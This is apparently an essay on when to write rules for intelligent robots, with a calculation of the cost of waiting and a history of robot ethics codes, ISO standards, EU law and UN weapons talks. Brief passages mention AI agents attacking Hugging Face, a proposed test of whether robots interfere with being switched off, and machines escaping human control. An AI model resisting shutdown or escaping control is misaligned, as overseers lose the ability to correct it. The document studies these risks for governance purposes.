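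Gradual progress might also provide notice. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. They found little sign of sudden jumps in ability on narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% in the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, leading models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

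A steady rise makes it easier to prepare, because people can watch it happen. But it doesn't give them an agreed date to start, and a smooth average over thousands of office tasks could hide a jump in one dangerous skill. The tasks were also all text-based, so the trend is weak evidence of when a robot will be able to lift someone out of a bath.

In September 2026, after the agents' attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were building systems they could not control. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times reported that policymakers from Washington to Sacramento were rushing to impose safeguards.

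The experts still didn't agree. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon doubted that an AI system could easily make a deadly virus, since one misplaced step can ruin the process. So Yudkowsky was right that even a dramatic event would leave specialists divided, but he may have underestimated what politicians will do without a consensus. Still, the politicians reacted after agents had broken into a real company, and a similar delay with strong robots could lead to deaths.

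An early reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on the forum LessWrong suggested building an alarm that would work. For robots, a government could pass a law now that takes effect once independent testers find a robot that can complete, say, half of a set of unfamiliar household jobs. People would then only have to agree that the robot had passed the test, not that AGI was near. Someone would still have to write the law before a robot passed.

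### What ten years of waiting costs

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to finish the rules. Let F(t) be the chance that a dangerous intelligent robot exists by year t. If people start work on a rule in year s and need L years to bring it into effect, the chance that the robot comes first is

F(s + L).

No survey has asked for F(t), but the dates from the 2023 AI Impacts survey can stand in for it. On high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points rises by two percentage points a year. If a rule takes ten years, one begun in 2026 is ready in 2036, and the chance that the machine comes first is

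F(2036) = 10% + 9 × 2% = 28%.

If work starts in 2036 instead, the chance is

F(2046) = 10% + 19 × 2% = 48%.

The estimated chance of full automation of labour is 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, an average rise of only about half a percentage point a year.

| Survey question | Work starts in 2026 | Work starts in 2036 | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 28% | 48% | 20 points |
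| Full automation of labour | Just under 10% | About 15% | About 5 points |

The added risk from waiting doesn't depend on the ten-year lead time. If rules took only three years, both figures for high-level machine intelligence would be lower, but they would still be 20 points apart. A government that starts in 2036 would have to finish its rules immediately to run no more risk than one that starts in 2026 and takes ten years.

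The same calculation can also show when work on the rules should start. Suppose people will accept a 10% chance that the machine arrives before the rules do. Using the dates for high-level machine intelligence, the rules must be ready by 2027, so work should have started in 2017. Using the dates for full automation of labour, which sceptics like to quote, the rules must be ready by 2037, so work should start in 2027. Respondents put even odds of full automation 90 years away, but they also saw a 10% chance of it by 2037, so only about a year remains before work should start.

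These figures are only illustrative. Neither question was about dangerous robots. Those could come earlier, since a machine doesn't have to do every job to hurt people, or later, since respondents estimated when the technology would be feasible, not when companies would sell it. The straight lines are also a simplification. The line for high-level machine intelligence implies an 8% chance that it would exist by 2026, and it doesn't. Allowing for that lowers 28% to about 22% and 48% to about 43%, so the added risk from waiting is almost unchanged.

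Newer forecasts would make waiting look worse. Portfolio gives the 50% dates from the December 2024 survey, 2042 and 2098, but no 10% dates, so they can't fully replace the 2023 figures. If the 10% date for high-level machine intelligence stays at 2027 and the 50% date moves to 2042, a rule begun in 2026 has a 34% chance of being late. A rule begun in 2036 would take effect in 2046, four years after the 50% date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. If those estimates are right, even a rule begun today has roughly even odds of being late.

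Ng can reject all these dates. If intelligent robots are centuries away, F(2046) is close to zero and waiting adds almost no risk. But he would need to be very sure of his view. Someone who gives it a 90% chance of being right, and the survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance, should still think that waiting ten years adds two percentage points to the risk.

The sum also treats any rule as a good rule, and the sceptics' best point is that early rules may not fit. Suppose a rule begun in 2026 has a 30% chance of suiting the machine that eventually arrives, and one begun in 2036 has a 70% chance because its authors know more. These percentages are invented, but they show what matters. Using the dates for high-level machine intelligence, the chance of having a suitable rule in time is

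starting in 2026: 72% × 30% ≈ 22%

starting in 2036: 52% × 70% ≈ 36%.

Now waiting looks better. But a government that starts in 2026 can still revise its rule, beginning in 2036 with the same knowledge as a government that waited. It then has the same 36% chance of a suitable rule for a machine that arrives after 2046, plus some protection if the machine arrives between 2036 and 2046:

36% + (20% × 30%) ≈ 42%.

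Starting early and revising therefore beats waiting by six points. With the dates for full automation of labour, the advantage shrinks to about one and a half points, and a busy government might decide starting early isn't worth the trouble.

This assumes that the early rule does no damage to the later one. Companies that have paid to comply with a bad rule may fight to keep it, and officials may patch it when they should start again. In this example, early rules stop being worthwhile if they reduce the later rule's chance of fitting from 70% to below about 58%. The dispute about timing is therefore partly about how easily people can revise rules. Expecting a charter's mistakes to become law and stay there is a better reason to wait than only expecting robots to arrive late.

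A late rule is also not the same thing as a catastrophe. IDM notes that many frameworks for managing risk call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable" and would normally require action. The line for high-level machine intelligence happens to rise by ten points every five years, but it would reach that threshold only if the machine's arrival were certain to bring disaster. Suppose instead that an unregulated machine has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that good rules would prevent a fifth of those cases. Waiting ten years then adds

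20% × 5% × 1/5 = 0.2%,

or one chance in 500. That is far below the "intolerable" level, but few people would accept those odds on a catastrophe merely to put off some committee meetings.

### Rules that serve both near and distant concerns

The remaining objection to early guidelines is that they take effort away from reducing present harm. Ng worried about jobs, and the 2009 AAAI panel wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems. Time and money are limited, so this can happen. A ministry that spends a year studying whether robots have feelings may not address the gaps in a factory's safety rails.

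Several researchers have argued that people don't have to choose between near-term and long-term AI as often as they think. Seth Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thinks a more important division is between people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who care about society can support the same things, such as safety research and policies that apply to all AI systems. Baum expects that emphasising near-term AI will often help, because policymakers are more interested in it. Futurists can accept this emphasis and still get much of what they want.

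Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) also call the divide a mistake, in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI*. Methods for making today's systems reliable and understandable may help with more capable ones, and the institutions that govern AI now will probably influence how people govern it later. For example, an office that collects robots' black-box recordings and works out why a delivery robot hit a cyclist would be useful now, and in 20 years it would have the staff, legal powers and experience to investigate much worse accidents.

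Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) question the labels in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They say that people who call an issue "long-term" may mean that it involves more advanced AI, that its effects will last a long time, that it is uncertain, or that it is extreme. An issue often has some of these features but not others. Robot nannies already exist, but the effects of a child's attachment to one could last for decades, and nobody knows how serious they are. Autonomous weapons also exist, and they could kill on an enormous scale. The comparison with Mars seems persuasive partly because it describes a danger that is remote in every way, and few real robot problems are like that.

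Joint rules have limits. The 272 experts on the panel IDM describes thought cost-effective measures would reduce all 24 kinds of risk they considered, but that five of those risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. An off switch that protects people from a simple machine may not protect them from one that plans ahead.

A regulator could prepare for that by requiring manufacturers to test whether each new robot model interferes with attempts to switch it off. The test would cost very little, and for years every robot would presumably pass. Once a model failed, the regulator could withdraw it from sale, whether or not anyone agreed that AGI was near.

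## The robot rules that were written and the dates behind them

Governments, engineers and lawyers began writing rules for robots long before anyone agreed on when intelligent robots would arrive. Many of them gave a date or a time span, or at least said what they thought robots would never be. Their work therefore shows whether those who expected a long wait put off writing rules and those who expected robots soon finished faster.

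### A ten-year horizon

In early 2006 EURON, a network of European robotics researchers, brought scientists and scholars to Genoa for a week to discuss ethics. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) set out the results that July, drawing on contributions from more than 50 people. Gianmarco Veruggio, who heads a robotics school in Genoa, had coined the word "roboethics" in 2002.

The contributors looked ten years ahead because they thought they could reasonably project that far from the robots of the day. They thought it "premature" to consider consciousness, free will or emotions in robots, and they didn't examine whether people owe robots respect or rights. For the same reasons, they wrote about the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and didn't cover ethics built into the machines.

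This is the clearest case on record of a belief about dates shaping a set of robot rules. The contributors dropped some subjects and started on the others without delay, under the heading "Near Future Urgency", because they wanted to settle the ethics of robotics before a disaster forced them to, as had happened to nuclear physicists.

They were not sceptics like Brooks, either. They expected people to be living "in a few years" with robots that had autonomy and self-knowledge, in an engineer's sense of those words. A robot that learns from experience can do things its designers did not predict, and it doesn't have to be conscious for that. For humanoids, they asked standards committees to study international rules on five points:

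- a way for operators to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly
- hardware or software keys against illegal use
- a recorder like an aircraft's black box
- an identification number, like a car's
- encryption for the personal data a robot collects

The roadmap was not binding, and its contributors said they had no authority to issue a declaration of principles. Although they had deliberately limited themselves to the near future, they overlooked the robots that were doing the most physical harm at the time. Veruggio wrote that robotics had not yet had to deal with "dramatic situations", but robots had been killing factory workers since 1979. The chapter on industrial robots lists lost jobs and technical dependability as the problems, and recommends retraining and welfare policies.

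### What became of the Korean charter

South Korea's ministry said in March 2007 that it would finish its Robot Ethics Charter within the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007). The charter was going to include standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), a note in the journal Industrial Robot, reported that the charter was expected online in early June. Besides its household robots, the government hoped to have a robot that could perform surgery by 2018.

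Veruggio welcomed the plan but expected it to take much longer. In *Model behaviour*, he pointed out that a charter should contain answers and that the field was still working out the real questions. His reason for expecting a delay was unrelated to how far off the robots were.

A draft of South Korea's robot ethics charter circulated in 2007, but the government never seems to have adopted it. In March 2008, the country passed the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, mainly to build up the robot industry. The act created special investment companies and a kind of robot theme park called a "robotland". Article 18 says that the government "may" enact a charter on robot ethics. Another article requires a new plan for the industry every five years, and each plan must cover how to put the charter into practice, even though the charter is optional.

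The act also changed the charter's purpose. In 2007 the ministry had promised guidelines for "the robots themselves", but a year later the act defined the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, manufacture and use intelligent robots. Nothing in the act explains the change. The drafters may have concluded that nobody could program ethics into a robot, or that a law can only punish people.

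The act's definition of an intelligent robot is also modest. It covers any mechanical device that perceives its surroundings for itself, discerns circumstances and moves voluntarily. A good robot vacuum cleaner arguably qualifies, so South Korea could adopt the charter without waiting for "strong intelligence".

Although the robots had not arrived, many people in South Korea still took it for granted that companion robots would be everywhere within five or ten years, according to Lexing (2014), a French legal article. Young Lim Choi and colleagues presented a revised version of the charter at a robotics conference in London in 2019. The charter article was still in the act in October 2025, in the version listed by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025).

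By then the act also had a chapter on robots that travel outdoors, such as delivery robots. It requires insurance and a safety certificate, which the authorities can revoke. These rules date from 2023, when companies wanted to send robots along the pavement and the law did not provide for them. Work on the charter began more than 16 years before work on the delivery robot rules, but the rules came into force first.

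### Robots as tools and robots as persons

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, invited roboticists, lawyers and other scholars to write rules for robots in the real world. Alan Winfield was among them. The group thought Asimov's laws were the wrong model because they address robots as if robots were people. It published five principles the next year, which in brief are:

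1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People are responsible, not robots, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured objects, and nobody should use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
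5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

In London in 2007, Winfield had asked whose fault it is if an autonomous robot kills someone. The fifth principle partly answers that question. It rules out blaming the robot, but doesn't say how to divide the blame between a designer and an operator. The principles were not binding, and the group wrote and published them in less than a year. The group gave no date for intelligent robots because none of the five principles depends on one. They would apply to a welding arm and to a robot nurse that could hold a conversation.

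The national security exception is large because it leaves armed robots, the machines most clearly built to hurt people, outside the main rule against harm.

In *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014), Riek and Howard set aside films such as "Terminator" because dystopias draw attention away from everyday problems that they considered more important. They also postponed the question of how to build ethics into robots, although they thought it would need a lot of attention "in the near future". They didn't say that capable robots were a long way off.

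One everyday problem Riek and Howard raised is that the robot goes away when a research project ends. A child with autism or an old person living alone may have become attached to it, and losing it could undo the benefit of the therapy. Riek and Howard wanted researchers to plan for this before the project starts. They also wanted protocols for robots that touch people while bathing or lifting them, like those human carers already have.

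Another is the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a person secretly steers a robot that seems to be acting on its own. Riek and Howard cite a British provision that users should always be able to "lift the curtain". This rule is more useful now than in 2014 because companies promote humanoids with videos in which viewers can't tell whether a person is steering the robot.

The British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a voluntary guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. It asks manufacturers to look for ethical hazards as they already look for physical ones, such as sharp edges. They list what could go wrong, judge how likely and serious it is, and change the design. The hazards include deception, addiction to a robot, and a learning system that goes beyond its task.

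The European Parliament was more ambitious. In February 2017, after about two years of work, it voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions foreseeable "in the next 10 to 15 years", and suggested compulsory insurance for some robots, a register of advanced ones, and a code of conduct for engineers. The code would require "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", the same words Riek and Howard used, so their proposal seems to have had more influence than most academic proposals.

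In its resolution, Parliament treated Asimov's laws as rules for the designers, producers and operators of robots, because it held that nobody could convert the laws into machine code. But it also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, so that the robots themselves would be responsible for making good any damage they cause.

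A robot could be a legal person and pay damages without having feelings, just as a company can. If a robot injured somebody after learning from its manufacturer, its owner and a software supplier, a court might be unable to establish which of them was at fault. The victim could at least claim from the robot's own insurance fund, if it had one.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the idea in an open letter to the Commission. Sharkey, who had led the London debate, signed it. The signatories wrote that the idea rested on an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", a superficial understanding of unpredictability, and science fiction. They feared that manufacturers would use the new status to escape responsibility.

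Part of this is the sceptics' argument about what robots can do. But the signatories also had legal objections that would apply however capable robots became, so their case did not depend on when such robots might arrive. A robot treated in law like a human being might acquire rights to dignity or pay, and one treated like a company would still need people to make its decisions. The signatories concluded that legal personality was wrong for robots under any of these models.

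The experts largely won. The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in October 2020 Parliament itself asked for new rules to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU then extended its law on defective products to software, for products sold from December 2026. Someone injured by a robot will be able to claim against its manufacturer, much as they could with any other faulty product.

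### Rules for machines that already exist

Meanwhile, standards committees were working on more mundane hazards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards for manufacturers, but regulators and courts often treat them as the measure of good practice.

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which it divides into servants that move around a home, devices that a person wears or leans on, and machines that carry people. Work on it began in about 2006, the year of the Genoa meeting, and ISO published it in 2014. Manufacturers have to assess and reduce risks from batteries, moving parts, contact with people and many other sources. These include wrong decisions by the robot, such as mistaking a glass door for an open doorway. ISO evidently expected robots to be in homes fairly soon and to make mistakes.

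ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part for manufacturers and another for those who install the robots in factories. The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 one. It incorporated guidance that ISO had published separately in 2016 on robots that share a workspace with people, and it added cybersecurity requirements because a hacker can make a robot move. Fourteen years passed between the two editions, even though the committee didn't have to predict when robots would become dangerous.

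Neither standard deals properly with a humanoid that falls over when it loses power. In 2025, after companies had already begun shipping humanoids, an ISO group began drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that stay upright only by actively balancing. Companies that make such robots are taking part. Their knowledge of how their machines fall is useful, but they also have an interest in a standard that their current models can meet.

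The EU Machinery Regulation is binding law, unlike these standards. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it applies from 20 January 2027 to anyone who sells machinery in the EU. If a machine relies on machine learning for a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping, an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale.

The regulation also requires machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn to stay within their defined task and movement space. Their safety software must be able to record data about its decisions, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe.

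These provisions address much of what people have feared about intelligent robots. In effect, the regulation forbids manufacturers to sell a machine that could escape human control. It doesn't mention consciousness or rebellion, and it applies equally to a forklift truck that learns. It specifies a result, which Collingridge would have liked, and leaves the method to engineers. But nobody has a proven method for a machine that can plan ahead. Although an assessor could confirm that a forklift obeys a correction on the day of the test, no existing kind of test could establish that a far more capable robot would always do so.

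Most of what the 2006 roadmap asked for has become European law. The Machinery Regulation covers recording, protection against tampering, and limits on what a learning machine may do. Machinery already had to carry identifying marks, and the EU's data protection law has applied to personal data since 2018. The roadmap may not have caused any of this, since black boxes and serial numbers are fairly obvious ideas. But the people who met in Genoa picked problems that lawmakers could act on, and the last of these rules takes effect more than 20 years after their meeting.

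### AI laws and humanoid guidelines

The EU's AI Act regulates software according to how it is used, and it can cover a robot's software. Systems the act classes as high-risk need risk management, human oversight and record-keeping, among other things. These requirements were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

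The Commission's stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. Businesses had also complained about the cost. Neither argument depends on intelligent machines being far off, and the delay came in a year when AI was advancing very quickly.

China has concentrated on humanoid robots. In July 2024, several industry and legal bodies in Shanghai published voluntary guidelines under which humanoids should not threaten people's safety and should protect human dignity. Makers should also install risk warnings, prepare for emergencies and train users. When the guidelines were published, almost no humanoids were working among the public. In early 2026, China's industry ministry followed with a plan for a set of humanoid standards, which cover safety and ethics as well as components, computing and applications. Officials expected mass production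 soon and started on the rules early, though mainly to help the industry grow.

South Korea's general AI law passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, and to manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as health care and transport. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The law would cover household humanoids mainly because of what they are used for, and none of its articles depends on how intelligent they are.

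### Weapons without a treaty

The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation exclude weapons, and the British principles in effect do too. Limits on autonomous weapons depend on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty under which governments have banned or restricted weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons.

These machines were already close enough to worry about when Congress set dates for their arrival, years before diplomats started discussing limits. Georgia Tech's *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, an essay by a roboticist who worked for the American army and navy, recalls that Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The army missed the ground vehicle target by a wide margin.

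In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one finished by the end of that year. The members instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants governments to ban weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

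The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a proposal needs only a majority to pass.

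### How long the rules took

| Rules | Whom they bind | What their authors expected of robots | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURON roadmap | Nobody | Autonomous, learning robots within a few years; consciousness too remote to discuss | About a year, from funding in 2005 to release in July 2006 |
| Korean charter | Developers, makers and users, if the government ever enacts it | "Strong intelligence" in the near future; a robot for every family by 2020 | Apparently still not enacted 20 years after drafting began |
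| British principles | Nobody | Robots remain tools | Less than a year |
| European Parliament's resolution | Nobody; it is a request to the Commission | New legal problems within 10 to 15 years; perhaps electronic persons in the long run | About 2 years |
| ISO 13482 | Makers who adopt it | Helpers in the home that sometimes decide wrongly | About 8 years |
| ISO 10218 | Makers and installers who adopt it | More industrial robots working beside people | 14 years between editions |
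| EU Machinery Regulation | Anyone selling machinery in the EU | Machines that go on learning after they are sold | 5 years and 9 months, from proposal to application |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Companies that supply or use such AI | No forecast needed; the duties depend on use | 6 years and 7 months, or 7 years and 3 months for AI in products |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody so far | Weapons that already exist or soon will | 13 years, with at least 2 more to come |

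The times aren't strictly comparable. Those for the EU laws start at the formal proposal, which followed years of preparation, and the gap between editions of ISO 10218 includes some years when nobody was revising it. But the differences are too large for these details to explain. A non-binding charter can take only a year or two to write, while binding laws took six or seven years, and a treaty that needs everyone's consent may never be agreed.

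The ten-year lead time in the earlier calculation about waiting was therefore a little pessimistic for European law and too optimistic for weapons.

### Did distant dates delay the rules?

A belief that robots are far off does not seem to be the main reason rules for them have been delayed. The Korean ministry expected intelligent robots sooner than almost anyone else, yet it apparently never adopted its charter. The roadmap put conscious machines outside its ten-year horizon and was finished in about a year. Rules have been slow even for existing dangers, as governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 without agreeing on a binding limit.

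The reasons people gave for delay were also not about how far off dangerous robots are. The Commission said it delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards were late. In Geneva the obstacle was opposition from military powers, which have something to lose from a ban because the weapons work. In 2020 the South Korean government issued ethical standards for AI that it said were meant to avoid constraining research and industrial growth, which is a reason to regulate lightly however near the machines are.

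Nobody seems to have published a reason for abandoning the Korean charter, so any explanation is an inference. The robots it anticipated didn't arrive, and officials may have lost interest as 2020 approached. The manufacturers' association had wanted practical guidelines instead, and by 2023 it had some for delivery robots. Kerr suspected in 2007 that the plan had little to do with ethics. He thought the government wanted to create a market for domestic robots and to make up for the workers it would lose because of the country's very low birth rate. If he was right, the charter had served most of its purpose once newspapers reported it. The 2008 act gives his view some support, because far more of it deals with investment than with conduct.

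There is better evidence that beliefs about dates changed what the rules were about. Veruggio and his colleagues said they left out robot consciousness and robots' own ethics because they were looking only ten years ahead. The 2018 letter opposed electronic personhood partly because its signatories thought Parliament had overestimated robots. In both cases, doubts about intelligent machines shifted the rules from robots' morality towards people's duties.

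That shift had other causes besides doubts about dates. The British group believed on principle that people should be responsible for robots. Riek and Howard wanted to keep Hollywood from distracting their colleagues. Lawyers had a simpler motive. Product safety law already had inspectors and courts to enforce it, and lawyers could extend it to robots without deciding what a robot is.

All this evidence comes from rules that somebody started to write. If officials somewhere decided in 2007 that robots were too remote to bother with, they probably produced no document, and their delay would be almost impossible to find now. We can therefore see that sceptics could write rules quickly, but not how many never tried. The examples also come mostly from Europe and South Korea.

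Slow committees are a bigger problem now than in 2007 because expectations are changing much faster. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, on when robots will be part of people's daily lives. Three years ago he would have said probably not in his lifetime, two years ago maybe in ten years, and now he says in five to ten years, which means by 2036 at the latest. His forecast may be too early, since his employer develops AI for robots and past forecasts of household robots have usually been too early. But if he is right and the next edition of ISO 10218 takes as long as the last one, it will come out in 2039, at least three years after robots become part of daily life.
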